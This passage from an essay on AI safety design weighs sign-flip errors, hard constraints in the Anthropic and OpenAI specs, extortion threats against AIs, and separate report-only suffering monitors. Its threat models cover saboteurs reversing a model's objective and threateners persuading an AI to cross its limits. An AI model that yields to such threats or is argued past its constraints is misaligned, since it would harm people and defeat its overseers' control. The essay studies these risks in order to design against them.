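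These experiments measured behaviour when the training objective was correct, but separation concerns what happens when it is wrong. A saboteur could make a model more toxic by reversing the direction that developers use to steer it away from toxicity, and the model trained on toxic data already behaved worse before any correction. Tice and colleagues came closest to testing an error when they checked whether their training on text about well-behaved AIs would protect a model against emergent misalignment, and it did not. So exposure to bad examples seems to help developers who have control of a model, but nobody has shown that it helps after they lose control.

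### Limits on what the AI itself does

If designers can't keep a model ignorant of extreme harm, they can still choose the form of its rules. They can use an outcome ranking, which scores every state of the world regardless of who brings it about, or an action limit, which only forbids the AI to do certain things. AI companies use action limits for the harms they consider most serious.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a set of written principles that it calls a constitution. The company prefers judgement to rules for most decisions, but it also lists hard constraints, which cover "high-stakes behaviors in which Claude should never engage". One example, according to Fortune (2026), is giving meaningful assistance with bioweapons attacks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, lists red lines, under which the models "should never be used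 to facilitate critical and high severity harms", such as crimes against humanity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found these red lines unchanged in the October 2026 version.

Both companies' limits apply to what the model does or helps with. OpenAI's wording is a little broader, because whether someone is using a model to facilitate a crime depends on what that person does with the answer. Under either wording, the model doesn't have to decide whether crimes against humanity or extinction would be worse, or prevent those crimes wherever they occur.

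This affects how an AI responds to threats. Suppose an extortionist tells an AI that runs the good world to help him with an attack that would kill everyone, and there is a one in ten chance that he will create a world of torture if it refuses. Extinction scores 0 on V, while refusing has an expected score of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −10, so an AI that maximises V helps him. An AI with an absolute limit refuses whatever the numbers are, and an extortionist who knows this has no reason to ask. If he asks anyway, the expected outcome is 10 points worse than if the AI had helped.

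A threatener cannot use the limit as leverage, because only the AI's own actions can break it. If he tortures someone, that is terrible, but the AI has not broken its limit. This holds only if the AI treats the limit as a constraint on each action. If its goal were instead to minimize its own violations, he could threaten to retrain it to assist in five attacks unless it assisted in one now, and it would agree.

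Limits on an AI's actions don't stop threats aimed at the actions it may still take. The same extortionist could ask for money, which no hard constraint forbids, and whether he gets it depends on how the AI weighs outcomes within its limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes OpenAI's idea of minimising harm as respecting firm boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A threatener can appeal to the second part, because an AI that foresees torture if it doesn't pay has a reason to pay. Designers who want to reduce this leverage therefore still need a shared label or a policy of refusal.

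Limits could also be open to persuasion. The constitution says that Anthropic wants Claude to "understand and ideally agree with the reasoning" behind its limits. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* criticises this as an apparent invitation to debate with the model. A threat is an argument for crossing a limit just this once. But a model that understands the reason for a limit may also be more likely to apply it to cases that nobody wrote down. Anthropic acknowledges that people and models can apply rigid rules badly in unforeseen situations.

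The effect of a sign flip on a limit depends on how the limit is implemented. A rule enforced by separate code would survive the reversal of U, and the flipped AI would do the worst that the rule allowed. If the developers teach the limit through the same reward as everything else, both may reverse together, as happened with GPT-2, whose labellers had instructions to reject explicit text. Reversing a ban on helping with bioweapons would lead to mass death. Reversing a ban on crimes against humanity could lead to something worse, because international law includes torture among them. As with the kitchen robot, a list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones.

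The principle in OpenAI's Model Spec that comes closest to approved effects is about controlling and communicating side effects. Mowshowitz notes with regret that the October 2026 version moved it from the highest level of authority, which users can't override, to one they can. Under a new rule at the highest level, a model should treat its side effects as real even when the task looks like a test.

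### Who would notice the suffering

A natural objection to this approach is that somebody has to care about extreme suffering, and an AI that cannot tell such suffering from death may be the only one in a position to notice it. The person who opened the discussion in *Don't even think about hell* asked whether AIs should sometimes think about hell so they can stop it.

A Task AGI might schedule work in a large data centre where one customer is running simulated minds in constant agony. The AI did not cause this, so its list of approved effects does not cover it. It treats the customer's program as just a large job. An AI acting on V would try to stop the program, or at least report it.

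Yudkowsky's labels still let the AI mark events as bad and describe them to its operators, so it does not have to be blind to suffering in general. It lacks only the distinction between death and anything worse. People already know that distinction and can decide what to do about the data centre. This arrangement suits a limited system whose operators can read its reports, and it leaves the decision to the people whose values are at stake.

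The reply is weaker when the AI works too fast or on too large a scale for people to follow. If it had to choose within seconds between a plan that risks extinction and one that risks torture, no operator could step in. Ignorance can also make the AI's reports worse. In experiments by Li, Chen and colleagues, models became steadily better at recognising toxic text as they saw more of it in training, so a model that had read little about suffering might miss cases an operator would want to hear about.

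Designers could use a separate monitor to detect extreme suffering, one that has a detailed description of it but can only send reports. Reversing the monitor would do little harm. If one job in 10,000 involved severe suffering, a reversed monitor would raise the alarm about the other 9,999, and the operators would soon realise that something was wrong.

The monitor must not be connected directly to the powerful AI, though. If the AI acted on the monitor's reports automatically, the two would form a single system that represents the worst outcomes and uses them to choose its actions. An extortionist could threaten that system with torture, and an error in the connection could make it try to cause torture. To keep the two separate, people have to read the reports and decide what to do, but people are slower than the AI and can be threatened themselves.
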